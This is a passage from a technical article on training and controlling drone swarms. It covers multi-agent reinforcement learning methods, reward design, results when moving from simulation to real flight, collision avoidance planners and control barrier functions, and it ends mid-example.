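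Yu and colleagues suggest that clipping also reduces non-stationarity, because each agent's teammates change less between updates. In their tests on the video game StarCraft, a clipping limit of 0.05 slowed learning on several maps but gave consistently high final performance, while limits of 0.2 and above often gave worse policies. On difficult tasks, reusing each batch of data 15 times also hurt performance, while reusing it five or ten times worked well. These results fit their explanation, although the experiments did not measure non-stationarity directly.

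MAPPO does not solve credit assignment the way COMA does. With a team reward, all three drones get essentially the same advantage of 2, including one that duplicated another's work. MAPPO relies instead on averaging over thousands of flights, in which useful moves come before good results more often than useless ones do. This difference is harder to detect with more drones, because each drone's results depend more on its teammates' luck.

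### Other ways to train

MADDPG, which Lowe and colleagues introduced in 2017, also trains with a central critic. Its actor outputs one exact action, such as a speed, instead of a probability for each move. The critic receives every agent's action, and training adjusts each agent's output to raise the critic's estimate. MADDPG also reuses old data, whereas MAPPO discards each batch. Because each agent can have its own reward and critic, MADDPG can train competitors as well as teammates. Amato says few researchers still use it, although the central critic is now widely used.

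In independent learning, each agent treats its teammates as part of the environment. IPPO, the independent version of PPO, gives the critic only one agent's observations. Yu and colleagues found that it matched MAPPO on most StarCraft maps. They also tested both on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. With two players, IPPO averaged 24.0 points out of 25 and MAPPO 23.9. With five players, IPPO's average fell to 20.8, while MAPPO's was 23.0.

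Menor de Oñate and van Kampen compared the two methods on a task closer to drone search. Seven simulated robots explored a map with 141 targets, some of them out of reach inside obstacles. Each robot sensed its surroundings with simulated laser beams that reached a fifth of the way across the map. The team tried three rewards. The local reward paid a robot for the targets it found itself, the team reward paid every robot for every target, and the mixed reward added a fifth of the team's finds to the robot's own. The robots found this many targets:

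| Reward | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 115 | 97 |
| Mixed | 114 | 113 |
| Team | 47 | 82 |

With the team reward, a robot's reward rose even when a teammate found a target on the far side of the map. IPPO's critic could not predict this rise because it had no information about the far side, whereas MAPPO's critic received a map of every robot, target and obstacle. Both methods still found fewer targets with the team reward than with the local one, although the team reward matches the goal of the mission. The local reward makes credit assignment trivial, but it also makes teammates compete. The IPPO robots trained with it often followed similar paths and took targets from one another.

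These numbers are tentative because Menor de Oñate and van Kampen could train only once for each setting. With three robots and a team reward, IPPO found 107 targets and MAPPO found 91, the opposite of the result with seven robots. They point out that the three IPPO robots stayed within sensing range of one another, so the critic had the necessary information. A central critic probably helps most when an agent's reward depends on events beyond the range of its own sensors, but this experiment is too small to establish that.

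Amato counts IPPO as centralised training when all the agents pool their data to train one network, as they did in these experiments. Fully decentralised training uses only local information to update local networks, and it is the only choice if the drones must learn in the field without a simulator or any way to pool their data. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) chose it in *Probabilistic Energy Modeling Unifies Versatile Swarm Control* even though they had a simulator. Their policies reached success rates of 96% to 100% in simulations of 10 to 100 drones crossing an area with obstacles.

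Amato points out that, under mild assumptions, central and local critics lead to the same average update to the policy. A central critic works better when teammates change, but it makes individual updates noisier and becomes hard to train with many agents.

### One policy for different swarm sizes

The simplest way to train a large group is parameter sharing, in which every drone runs a copy of the same network. The drones still behave differently because their observations differ. Sharing also speeds up learning, since three drones supply the network with three times as much experience as one drone would.

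However, a shared policy cannot run on a larger swarm unchanged, because an ordinary neural network accepts a fixed number of inputs. Wang and colleagues' policy receives seven numbers about each of the other drones, with three for relative position, three for relative velocity and one for distance. That makes 14 inputs with three drones and 63 with ten, so a policy trained for three drones cannot run on ten without changes and retraining.

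Menor de Oñate and van Kampen avoided this problem with their laser beams. Each of the 36 beams measures the distance to the nearest robot, target and obstacle, which makes 108 numbers whatever the size of the swarm. They trained policies with seven robots and ran them with 2 to 20, on maps with 100 targets. Policies trained with local or mixed rewards found nearly all the reachable targets in the larger groups, while those trained with the team reward levelled off at about 45 targets.

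Another solution is to fix the number of neighbours each drone exchanges data with. In *Network Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Consensus Control of Quadcopters*, Mahran, Gamal and colleagues (2026) trained three agents to gather at a common point while each exchanged data with only two others. They then copied the three policies across groups of up to 250 simulated agents without retraining. Three agents took about four seconds to settle, with an average error of about a millimetre. A hundred took 12.5 minutes, with an error of 16 centimetres, because information had to pass along a chain of neighbours. The agents in the large groups were massless points, which can gather in one place without colliding. The test shows that the policies can run in groups much larger than the one they were trained in, but not how well real drones would perform.

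Attention lets a drone's network handle a varying number of neighbours. The software uses learned parameters to compute a score for each neighbour from the drone's own data and the neighbour's. It converts the scores into positive numbers and divides each by their total to get a weight. If two neighbours' numbers are 3 and 1, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If a third neighbour arrives and its number is 1, the weights become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The software then multiplies each neighbour's data by its weight and adds up the results. The sum is the same length for two neighbours or twenty, so the rest of the network does not have to change.

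Zhou and colleagues used attention to weight each drone's six nearest neighbours. When the drones were near their intended spacing, the weights were almost equal. When they were spread out, the nearest three received more weight, as did a neighbour on a collision course. The researchers inferred these patterns partly from a second, simpler model that explained about 62% of the variation in the weights, so the patterns only partly account for the policy.

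Drones can also learn what to send one another. In *Communication-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative UAV Deployment*, Fan, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drones to act as radio relays for moving users on the ground. At each step, each drone sends 64 numbers to every neighbour with a strong enough radio link and uses attention to combine the messages it receives. Training adjusts the parameters that produce these numbers, along with the rest of the policy, to increase the team's reward, and nobody assigns the numbers meanings.

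With five drones, ten users and limited sensing, the new method covered 76% of the users on average, compared with 65% without messages and 68% for a MAPPO policy. A planner with full information covered 84% but was too slow to use in flight. The messages seem to have helped the drones divide the work, since the share of covered users within reach of more than one drone fell from 19% without messages to 12% with them. When every drone could observe all the users, MAPPO matched the new method at 77%, so the new method was useful mainly when the drones had little information of their own. Learned messages make failures harder to investigate, because 64 unlabelled numbers are much harder to interpret than an auction bid.

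### Designing the reward

A reward for flying drones usually has to combine several aims. Wang and colleagues added four terms at every step of a hundredth of a second:

reward = progress + smoothness + spacing + crash

- **Progress** is roughly the distance in metres by which the drone has come closer to its next waypoint, with 5 points for arriving.
- **Smoothness** subtracts a tiny amount for fast rotation and for abrupt changes of command.
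- **Spacing** subtracts points when another drone is close and getting closer, and more when it is closing fast.
- **Crash** subtracts 0.5 for every step in which two drones are too close, and 30 for leaving the flying area.

The weights matter as much as the choice of terms. Suppose two drones fly straight at each other at 5 metres a second each, and each is also heading for its next waypoint. In one step, each gains about 0.05 points for progress. At the minimum safe separation, the spacing term subtracts 7.4 points and the crash term 0.5, so one step there outweighs more than 150 steps of progress. The penalties start before the drones get that close and grow as they approach, which makes them easier to learn from than a sudden penalty. Wang and colleagues also let the simulated flight continue after a collision, so the drones could keep learning the main task while they gradually learned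 to avoid one another.

Too heavy a penalty for collisions can keep a robot from learning to search safely. Menor de Oñate and van Kampen gave a robot one point for a target and subtracted a seventh of a point for a collision, because with larger penalties the robots learned not to move at all. Suppose that an untrained robot moving at random averages 0.1 targets and 0.2 collisions per step. With the small penalty it gains about 0.07 points per step, so moving is better than standing still, which scores 0. With a penalty of a whole point it loses 0.1 points per step, so standing still becomes the better policy, and the robot never gets the experience it needs to learn to search without colliding. The drawback of the small penalty was that some of the trained robots still ran into obstacles.

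A reward can also go wrong by leaving something out. Mahran and colleagues at first rewarded their agents for coming together. The agents met but then drifted along as a group, which nothing in the reward discouraged, so the researchers added a term for slowing down after meeting. How a reward measures progress can also matter. Wang and colleagues rewarded drones for getting closer to a waypoint, so a drone that circles back loses what it gained. If they had rewarded drones for being near the waypoint, a drone could have collected points indefinitely by hovering beside it.

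Swarm size also affects the balance. Wang and colleagues' spacing term adds up the penalties from all the other drones, so in a large swarm it can outweigh the reward for progress even if the weights work for two drones. Zhou and colleagues average over neighbours instead. They use a common set of reward terms for keeping together, avoiding collisions, matching velocities and following the task, and change the weights for each mission.

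Even a carefully weighted penalty discourages collisions without ruling them out. In Wang and colleagues' simulated flights around a figure of eight, two drones never collided, but with three the collision rate was 10.5%. Average lap time also rose, from 2.6 seconds for a single drone to 3.4 for two and 4.0 for three.

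## How learned swarm controllers perform on real drones

Wang and colleagues counted those collisions in a simulator, and simulators leave out some physical effects and sources of error. Real motors respond late, position estimates contain errors, and the air from one drone's rotors pushes down on any drone below it. Researchers call the loss of performance when a policy moves from simulation to real hardware the sim-to-real gap.

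A real flight proves less the more outside help the drones had. Many laboratories use motion capture, in which cameras around the room track markers on each drone and supply its position many times a second. The drone then does not have to estimate where it is.

In *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Batra, Huang and colleagues (2021) reported what they believed was the first team of real drones to fly on policies that were trained entirely in simulation and directly set each motor's thrust. To narrow the gap between simulation and real flight, they simulated delays in the motors' response and added random errors to the thrust and to each drone's measured position, speed and orientation, in amounts estimated from real drones. Policies that rely on exact measurements do badly under these conditions, so training favours policies that tolerate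 errors. Domain randomisation goes further by varying physical properties such as mass or friction between simulated runs, in the hope that the real drone's properties fall within the simulated range.

The drones were Crazyflies, palm-sized quadcopters with a 168 MHz processor and 192 kilobytes of memory. The networks from the main simulations were too large for them, so the team trained one with only about a thousand parameters, which ran onboard 500 times a second. Up to eight drones flew at once, and in one test two teams of four swapped places by flying through each other. They reached 4 metres a second, compared with 1 for a conventional collision-avoidance method, and they recovered from the downward airflow beneath other drones, which the simulator did not model. But motion capture supplied the positions and velocities, and the team tested obstacle avoidance only in simulation. The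 flights are good evidence that a tiny learned network can control real motors among moving neighbours, but they provide little evidence about whether it could do so with the drones' own sensors.

### Correcting what the simulator leaves out

Varying a simulator's settings only helps with effects that the simulator models. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, tested an alternative on two real ground vehicles. Their policy chooses among simple moves, such as driving 20 centimetres ahead, and a low-level controller on each vehicle measures the motion and corrects it until the move is complete. The policy doesn't need an accurate model of the wheels, because the controller makes each move come out nearly the same in simulation and in reality.

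Liu and colleagues also derived a limit on the damage from any remaining mismatch. Suppose that the same move from the same state ends, on average, at most a distance *ε* apart in simulation and in reality, and that the expected reward changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance. The expected rewards in simulation and in reality then differ by at most

*γLε* / (1 − *γ*)

where *γ* is the discount on later rewards. With *γ* = 0.99, the limit is 99 times *Lε*, because errors carry over from one move to the next. Halving the mismatch halves the limit. This is a worst case, and it assumes that the rewards themselves are the same in both settings.

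In the real tests, the vehicles covered 19.4 centimetres of the 20-centimetre move with the new method, but only 13.4 with domain randomisation. They completed 36 of 40 runs with the new method and 14 with domain randomisation. With two other methods, which adapt to a vehicle's physical behaviour from its recent motion, they completed 20 and 21.

The difference may not be due entirely to the controller. Liu and colleagues also made the vehicles wait for a signal from one coordinating vehicle before each move, which synchronised them but slowed them down and gave the team a single point of failure. The vehicles also relied on external motion capture for their positions, though they detected obstacles with onboard laser scanners.

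Low-level control also matters in the air, especially when a load pulls on the drones. In *Decentralized Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), three drones carried a 1.4-kilogram load on one-metre cables. They controlled the load's position and orientation by changing their own positions. Each drone ran a policy trained with MAPPO, which received the drone's own state and the load's current and desired positions and orientations. The drones exchanged no messages and responded to one another only through the load's movement.

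The policy output a desired acceleration and rotation rate, and a low-level controller converted these into rotor speeds. The controller first estimated the pull of the cable:

external force = mass × accelerometer reading − estimated thrust

The controller calculated the thrust from the measured rotor speeds and attributed any remaining acceleration to forces from the cable or the air. It compensated for those forces, which kept the effect of the policy's commands close to what it had been in training. In simulation, a policy that set the total thrust without this correction never took off. Batra and colleagues' drones did not need such a controller, probably because the forces missing from the simulator are smaller for drones that fly freely.

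In the real flights, the policy and controller ran onboard on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, while motion capture tracked the drones and the load. The team compared the policy with a leading central controller by moving the load 2 metres while turning it. The policy's typical error was 0.52 metres and 23 degrees, compared with 0.45 metres and 16 degrees for the central controller. Both sets of errors cover the time the load was moving towards its target, which favours the central controller because it followed a gradual path instead of aiming straight for the end point.

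The policy took 6 milliseconds to compute each action, whatever the size of the team, while the central controller took 78 milliseconds for three drones and 267 for six. However, the policy, which had not been trained on moving targets, was much less accurate when the load had to follow a figure of eight, with an error of 0.82 metres compared with 0.10. With four drones instead of three, its error in the first test rose to 0.92 metres and 43 degrees.

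Zeng and colleagues then switched off one of the three drones in flight. It hung beneath the load as extra weight, but the other two could still move the load and turn it in all but one direction. A version of the policy that also received the teammates' states had an error of 1.50 metres, compared with 0.67 for the simpler policy, and the load swung strongly. The state of a switched-off drone was unlike anything in that version's training data, while the simpler policy did not receive this input. The simpler policy's advantage may not carry over to a search, because drones that fly separately have no shared load through which to sense their teammates' movements.

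### Fine-tuning on real data

A policy that works well in simulation is sometimes unreliable on real aircraft. Hickling, Wynne and colleagues trained a policy for two drones that build a shared map in *Shared Voxel-Map-Based Cooperative Indoor UAV Guidance* (2026). Each drone carried a laser scanner and a companion computer, which ran the policy and estimated the drone's position from the scans and its motion sensors, without GPS or motion capture. The drones exchanged map updates by radio about five times a second. The policy received a 9.75-metre square of the map around the drone, so it could account for walls that only the other drone had scanned.

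In simulated corridors, the trained policy brought both drones to their goals without a collision in 90.3% of trials. A*, a standard method for finding the shortest route on a map, did so in 55.0%, partly because it treated the other drone as an obstacle and sometimes stalled. But the real drones were less stable under the trained policy. Their scanners picked up false obstacles around the drones' own bodies, and their motors responded with delays that the simulator had not reproduced.

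The team therefore recorded real sensor data while a cautious A*-based controller flew the drones. It then trained the policy further on this data to reduce the squared difference between the policy's commands and the controller's. A little of this training helped, but more tended to make the policy worse, possibly because it was losing what it had learned in simulation and becoming a copy of the cautious controller.

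After fine-tuning, the two drones completed all ten runs on each of five courses in an arena of 13 by 8 metres. On one course, a drone waited while the other passed through a narrow gap, although they had no rule for taking turns. The fifty successes are encouraging but statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, or about 26% for any single course. Separate safety software also checked the distances to obstacles and to the other drone, and at one point pushed a drone onto a wider path, so the results are evidence for the whole system in one arena more than for the policy alone.

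### Nano-drones with everything onboard

Hickling and colleagues' drones could carry a laser scanner and a graphics processor. A Crazyflie can carry neither, but Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LEARN*, still managed to fly six of them without motion capture. The processor and memory were the same size as in Batra and colleagues' drones, and each aircraft weighed 47 grams with its sensors. All the computing during flight took place onboard:

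1. A simple planner computes a smooth path towards the goal, ignoring obstacles and other drones, and gives the policy a moving target point along it.
2. A downward-facing sensor measures how fast the ground is passing below, and software combines this with the height to estimate the drone's position.
3. Four small range sensors measure the distance to obstacles up to 2 metres away.
4. The drone broadcasts its position and velocity 50 times a second and keeps the data from its two nearest neighbours.
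5. The policy combines all this and sets the thrust of each motor.

The range sensors cover 45 degrees each, which leaves half the horizon out of view. During training, the critic received the true distances to nearby obstacles, which helped the policy learn not to fly into its blind spots.

The six drones flew 10-metre courses among obstacles, in a warehouse and outdoors, at up to 2 metres a second. A ground computer supplied only their goals. In another test, four drones had to swap places across a row of obstacles. Several drones used the same gap when the gaps were 50 centimetres wide, but they took different routes when the gaps were narrowed to 30 centimetres. A single drone also flew through a gap of 20 centimetres, about twice its own width. Chiu and colleagues describe the collision rate as near zero but do not give the number of flights, so the real tests show that the system can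 work but provide little evidence of how often it does.

The simulations give firmer numbers. Chiu and colleagues ran 50 trials with eight drones and compared the policy with two planners that require each drone to share its planned path. A trial counted as a success only if every drone reached its goal without a collision:

| Method | Straight crossing | Crossing paths |
|---|---|---|
| LEARN | 88% | 48% |
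| EGO-Swarm2 | 78% | 44% |
| HDSM | 30% | 34% |

The policy's lead over EGO-Swarm2 is only five trials out of 50 in the first test and two in the second, which could be luck. EGO-Swarm2's drones also flew nearly twice as fast. But both planners need detailed depth images or laser scans and a far more powerful computer, so matching them on a nano-drone's hardware is a substantial result even if the policy is no better.

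Much of the policy's success came from penalties that the team added to the reward in the later part of training. These were based on a control barrier function, a mathematical condition for staying safe. Without them, success on crossing paths fell from 48% to 14%. The drones did not compute the condition in flight, which saved processing time but meant that nothing enforced it.

The policy also needed few messages. Cutting the broadcasts from 50 a second to five made no clear difference to the success rate. This may not hold for faster flights. The simulated drones averaged about half a metre a second, so a neighbour moved only about 10 centimetres between messages at the lower rate. At 2 metres a second it would move 40 centimetres, more than four times the width of the aircraft.

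### One controller for several missions

Most learned policies perform one task. Zhou and colleagues trained separate policies for crossing obstacles, racing, holding formations and tracking, then froze them and trained a small network to combine them. For each task command, this network gives every policy a weight, and the drone acts on the weighted mixture. The software also divides distances by the intended spacing between drones, so a neighbour at twice that spacing produces the same input whether the spacing is half a metre or three metres. This lets one controller run on aircraft of different sizes.

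In simulated swarms of 10 to 100 drones among 10 to 50 obstacles, the learned controller's success rate stayed between 0.96 and 1.00. The simulations also tested five older controllers. Three were rule-based, including one that used Vásárhelyi and colleagues' flocking rules. These three performed worse as obstacles were added, and the success rate of one fell below 0.10. Repulsion from several obstacles at once can cancel out and leave a drone stuck. The other two repeatedly solved an optimisation problem to choose each drone's motion. They were safe in open spaces but failed in crowded ones, where no motion satisfied all their constraints. The learned controller needed 1 to 10 milliseconds per drone at every swarm size.

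These success rates are hard to compare with Chiu and colleagues' figures. Zhou and colleagues used ten random seeds for each setting. If each run counted only as a success or a failure, ten runs could not average 0.96, so the rate probably counts individual drones. In that case, a rate of 0.96 in a swarm of 100 means four drones fail. The comparison with older controllers also depends on how carefully the team tuned them. Vásárhelyi and colleagues' rules originally took thousands of simulated flights to tune for their own setting.

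The real flights were smaller, with up to 16 drones. Indoors, eight Crazyflies flew about half a metre apart through a series of narrow gates without touching. In a race through five hoops, they reached 2 metres a second, and the smallest gap between drones was close to the 5 centimetres that counted as a collision. Sixteen drones formed four letters in turn within 40 seconds.

The main article does not specify where the indoor drones' position data came from or which computer ran their policy. Motion capture seems likely, because each Crazyflie weighed 29 grams and could carry little of the kind of sensing hardware that Chiu and colleagues added. The indoor results are therefore weaker evidence of independent flight than those from the six drones in LEARN.

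Zhou and colleagues also tested what happens when drones drop out. Eight drones in two subgroups explored an indoor area, and a spot counted as explored only when at least two drones covered it at the same time:

| Test | Area explored |
|---|---|
| No losses | 97.7% |
| One drone lost from each subgroup | 98.2% |
| One whole subgroup lost | 91.1% |

The half-point improvement after losing two drones is small enough to be ordinary variation between runs. The remaining drones covered the gaps, and even losing a whole subgroup slowed the search without stopping it. A separate planner assigned the drones their goals while the learned controller handled the local flying, so the learned controller was not solely responsible for the recovery.

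Outdoors, the same controller flew larger, custom-built drones without retraining. They crossed from an underground car park into the open, and flew through dense woodland without GPS. In another flight, eight drones searched an unmapped area, and when one detected a target, it stayed to watch while the others kept searching. The controller relied on the drones' own position estimates and messages between them. Zhou and colleagues report no collisions in these flights, but caution that they cannot guarantee safety if sensing, positioning or communication gets much worse.

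### Larger swarms than in training

A network that accepts data on any number of neighbours can run in a larger swarm, but it may not fly well there, because crowded drones meet situations that were rare in training. Batra and colleagues trained a policy with eight simulated drones and then ran it in larger groups in the same room. They also tried giving it further training at each new size, which took about four hours, a fifth of the original training. These were the collisions per drone per minute:

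| Drones | Original policy | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 5.36 | 0.29 |
| 128 | 8.63 | 1.37 |

Further training clearly helps. Batra and colleagues conclude that even 128 drones can avoid collisions, and they attribute most of the remaining collisions to chain reactions, in which one crash knocks drones into others. That conclusion is too optimistic for real aircraft, because at 1.37 collisions per drone per minute, a typical drone would hit another within the first minute and, unlike a simulated drone, might not recover.

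Other designs also lose performance as the group grows. In *Scaling Swarm Coordination with GNNs*, Aguzzi, Domini and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on ten simulated agents in a flat world and tested it with 15 to 29. The policy used a graph neural network, which can combine messages from any number of neighbours. The agents still coordinated, but they finished farther from their goals as the group grew, and the decline became steeper beyond about 20 agents. In Mahran and colleagues' simulation, 250 agents using policies trained with three took about 32 minutes to gather and ended with an average error of 64 centimetres. Neither team tested its larger groups on real drones.

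Larger teams fail more often partly because a team succeeds only if every drone does. In Chiu and colleagues' straight crossing, increasing the team from eight drones to 24 reduced the share of individual drones that succeeded from 97.5% to 88.2%, and the share of trials in which the whole team succeeded from 88% to 16%. If each drone succeeded or failed independently, all 24 would succeed only about 5% of the time (0.882²⁴). The actual figure is higher because a collision usually involves two drones, which concentrates the failures in fewer trials.

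Even if every drone had kept its original success rate of 97.5%, a team of 24 would succeed only about 54% of the time by the same calculation. For the team to reach 90%, each drone would need a success rate of about 99.6%. Whether this matters depends on the mission. A search can usually continue after losing two of 24 drones, as long as the wreckage doesn't hurt anyone, but a team carrying a shared load may not be able to.

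### Flights outside the laboratory

Zhou et al. and Chiu et al. flew their drones outdoors. Batra et al., Zeng et al. and Hickling et al. flew theirs only indoors, sheltered from wind, and Batra et al. and Zeng et al. used cameras to locate the drones. All the results for swarms of 100 or more drones come from simulation.

Chiu and colleagues warn that strong wind, fast-moving obstacles and people could make their policy fail, because they trained it among fixed obstacles. The policy also has no memory or map, so a drone can get stuck in a dead end.

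Outdoor swarms controlled by hand-written rules have so far been larger than those using learned controllers. Vásárhelyi and colleagues flew 30 drones among obstacles in 2018, and Balázs and colleagues flew 100 in 2023. The largest real swarm in the learned-control experiments above had 16. The comparison is not entirely fair, because flying in open air with GPS is easier than crossing a wood without it. Still, no learned policy in these studies has yet been flown on close to the 100 drones used in the simulations.

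## Finding a path and avoiding collisions in real time

Some of the learned policies above set each motor's thrust directly, so neighbours can react only to a drone's current position and speed. A drone with a trajectory planner can broadcast its planned path, and can check that path against a map and its neighbours' paths before flying it.

### One planning cycle

Toumieh and Floreano (2024), in *High-Speed Motion Planning for Aerial Swarms in Unknown and Cluttered Environments*, describe the planner that the SwarmNxt drones later used. Suppose that a drone looking for the missing walker has to cross a wood. With the settings from their simulations, its software would go through these steps:

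1. Estimate the drone's position and velocity, for example from GPS or a laser scanner.
2. Update a map of the surrounding 20 by 20 by 12 metres, made up of about 180,000 cubes with 30-centimetre sides. A depth reading marks one cube as occupied and the cubes between it and the drone as free. The cubes behind it stay unknown.
3. Search the map for a short route towards the goal that keeps away from obstacles.
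4. Build a corridor of free space around the route and check for conflicts with the paths that other drones last broadcast. The software places a dividing plane halfway between the drone and each neighbour, and the drone must stay on its own side.
5. Compute a smooth trajectory inside the corridor, in nine steps of a tenth of a second, within the drone's limits on acceleration.
6. Broadcast the trajectory and start flying it.

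The last three steps repeat every 100 milliseconds, at the same moment on every drone. The route updates every 120 milliseconds and the map every 200.

The route search has two stages. It first finds the shortest route, then looks close to that route for one with more clearance, using a penalty for each cube near an obstacle:

penalty = 100 × (1 − *d* / 1.5)⁴

Here *d* is the distance to the obstacle in metres, up to 1.5. The penalty is 41 at 0.3 metres but only 6 at 0.75 metres, so the software takes a detour to avoid brushing a tree but not to gain a little more room.

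The search treats unknown cubes as free, because otherwise it might find no route. The corridor, however, contains only cubes the sensors have shown to be free. The drone can therefore head for the far side of a thicket without committing to fly through space its sensors have not covered. This caution slows the drones somewhat. In simulated flights through two forests and a wall with openings, they averaged 5.3 metres a second with their own sensor data and 6.0 when the software had the true position of every nearby obstacle.

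Each trajectory has to reach the other drones before the next round begins. In the simulations, the longest computation took 76 milliseconds and the slowest message took 15, which together fit within the 100-millisecond round. If a neighbour's message is late or lost, the drone keeps flying its previous trajectory, which the others have already planned around. The rounds also depend on synchronised clocks. Toumieh and Floreano point out that ordinary computer clocks can drift apart by 180 milliseconds, nearly two rounds, in half an hour, so the drones have to resynchronise them during a long flight.

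All ten simulated runs through the forests succeeded when the software slowed the drones in dense areas. When it aimed for top speed throughout, up to four runs in ten failed because the trajectories passed so close to obstacles that drones got stuck or hit something. These simulations assumed perfect position data and control. In Chiu and colleagues' trials with simulated nano-drones, the same planner succeeded only about a third of the time, so its success depends heavily on the test conditions.

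### Two drones head-on

The main methods for avoiding a neighbour are easiest to compare on one example. Two drones are 20 metres apart and flying straight at each other at a closing speed of 10 metres a second. Their centres must stay at least 1 metre apart, which is their combined safety radius. They have 2 seconds to gain that separation sideways, which takes a relative sideways speed of about 0.5 metres a second. If both swerve to their own right, each needs only about 0.25 metres a second.

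Reacting later makes this much harder:

| Distance when they react | Time left | Sideways speed for each drone | Minimum steady sideways acceleration for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 2 s | 0.25 m/s | 0.25 m/s² |
| 10 m | 1 s | 0.5 m/s | 1 m/s² |
| 5 m | 0.5 s | 1 m/s | 4 m/s² |

The speeds are correct only if the drones can change direction instantly. Real drones have to build up sideways speed, and halving the distance quadruples the acceleration they need.

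**Potential fields** steer each drone as if its goal attracted it and obstacles and neighbours repelled it. *Fly Safe* (2019) describes earlier work in which a person steered a whole group as one body while the fields prevented collisions and kept the formation. The calculation is simple. The 2014 flock's repulsion rule works this way. But when two drones meet head-on, each pushes the other straight back along the line between them. Unless a gust or a measurement error moves one off that line, they slow down and stop, facing each other.

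A single drone can get stuck in the same way at a local minimum, where the forces cancel out before the drone reaches its goal. If the goal pulls with a strength of 2, and a long wall in between pushes back with a strength of 6 divided by the drone's distance from it in metres, the drone stops 3 metres from the wall. A route search can find a way around the wall, but only within the map. Toumieh and Floreano's map extends 10 metres to each side, so a larger dead end could still trap the drone.

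*Heuristic Predictive Control for Multi-Robot Flocking in Congested Environments* (2024) criticises potential-field methods, including Vásárhelyi and colleagues' flocking rules, for reacting to the current situation without predicting how neighbours will move. *Number Adaptive Formation Flight Planning via Affine Deformable Guidance in Narrow Environments* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2025) adds that these methods are slow to bring drones into formation and do not prevent collisions reliably enough.

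**Velocity obstacles** do look ahead. A velocity obstacle is the set of relative velocities that would bring two drones too close within a chosen time. A velocity *v* belongs to it if

|*p* + *vt*| < *r*

at some moment *t* within that time, where *p* is one drone's position relative to the other and *r* is the combined safety radius. In the head-on case, the set contains every direction within about 3 degrees of straight ahead, and the smallest change that leaves it is the sideways 0.5 metres a second. In the reciprocal version, each drone makes half the change. If both made the whole change, each would then find the way clear, turn back towards its goal and have to swerve again.

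This method needs only the neighbours' positions and velocities, which a drone can measure with its own sensors or receive in short messages. However, it assumes that drones can change velocity instantly. In a perfectly symmetrical encounter, the drones need a common rule for which way to turn.

**Model predictive control** uses a model of the drone's motion to choose a series of commands for the next second or so. The drone carries out the first command, and the software then recalculates the whole series from the new state. Toumieh and Floreano's planner uses this method in step 5. Model predictive control accounts for limits on acceleration, but it requires more computing, and versions that use neighbours' planned paths also need longer messages.

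Planners can save computing time by working out possible manoeuvres in advance. *Primitive-Swarm* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave each drone a library of short trajectories and a record of the space each one would cross. In flight, the software discards trajectories that conflict with an obstacle or a neighbour and picks the best of the rest. This selection took less than a millisecond, and the team simulated 1,000 drones planning independently.

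*RVC-NMPC* (Krátký, Pěnička and colleagues, 2026) combines these methods by adding reciprocal velocity limits to a predictive controller that runs 100 times a second. In simulation, ten drones with a speed limit of 20 metres a second swapped places across a circle 20 metres wide. They took 3.1 seconds on average, compared with 4.5 using Toumieh and Floreano's planner, with no collisions in 100 trials for either method. However, RVC-NMPC works only in space without obstacles, which Toumieh and Floreano's planner can avoid.

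In a three-hour simulation, ten drones flew to more than 50,000 goals without coming closer together than the minimum distance. In nine real flights, three drones flew at up to 18 metres a second and never came within 1.8 metres of one another. They received one another's positions by radio ten times a second, with an average delay of 14 milliseconds. In simulation, collisions became much more common when the delay exceeded 100 milliseconds or updates came less than ten times a second.

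Krátký and colleagues do not guarantee safety. When no velocity satisfies every limit, their controller relaxes the limits so that it can still produce a command. This is sensible because a drone in flight has to do something, but it means that the evidence for the method has to come from the tests.

### The SwarmNxt flights

SwarmNxt provides better evidence from real drones, because its flights lasted much longer. In the first experiment, Toumieh and colleagues flew six drones in open space inside their motion-capture arena. The drones first swapped places across a circle, which brought them together in the middle, where they disturbed one another's air. Each then flew repeatedly to random points on the circle. In about two hours of flight, no drones collided, although 0.2% of messages were lost and some were late.

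In a two-minute measured flight, the drones averaged 1.9 metres a second and reached a top speed of 5. The planner kept a safety radius of 45 centimetres around each drone, so the planned positions of any two drones were always at least 90 centimetres apart. The drones came as close as 65 centimetres because they did not follow their plans exactly. The largest error was 31.5 centimetres. Adding half a drone's width, 13.5 centimetres, gives exactly the 45 centimetres allowed, so the radius was large enough but left no room for a larger error.

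The slowest plan in that flight took 86 milliseconds to compute, and the slowest message took 52. If the two had coincided, a trajectory would have arrived after the next round had started, and its receivers would have had to fall back on their previous trajectories. Toumieh and colleagues credit the planner's tolerance of late and lost messages for the lack of collisions. This is plausible, but they did not test it by flying with the fallback switched off.

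In a separate, smaller experiment, four drones flew among fixed obstacles for 30 minutes in total, using their own cameras to detect them. The other drones' cameras were not fully calibrated. Again, no drone hit an obstacle or another drone. Toumieh and colleagues attribute this to cautious settings. They would have to relax these settings in a more cluttered space, which they say would require more accurate distance estimates. The low-resolution images also make small, distant objects hard to detect.

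Neither experiment was long enough to establish a low collision rate. The six-drone swarm flew for two hours without a collision, but if collisions happen at random, that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5 an hour. The four drones flew among obstacles for half an hour without one, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 6 an hour. The flights also took place indoors, with precise positions supplied by an external system, so they provide little evidence about navigation in a real wood.

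### Control barrier functions

A planner can make mistakes, and a learned policy can produce a dangerous command in an unfamiliar situation. Engineers can add a filter that changes unsafe commands before they reach the motors. Many such filters use a control barrier function, a formula *h* that is zero or more when the drone is safe and negative when it is not. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

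rate of change of *h* ≥ −*γh*

where *γ* is a positive number that the designer chooses. The value of *h* may fall, but it has to fall more slowly as it approaches zero.

Suppose that a drone is flying straight towards a wall and must stay at least 1 metre away. If *x* is its distance from the wall, *h* = *x* − 1. The drone's approach speed is the rate at which *h* falls, so the condition becomes

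approach speed ≤ *γ*(*x* − 1)

With *γ* = 0.5 per second and a planner that asks for 4 metres a second, the filter does this:

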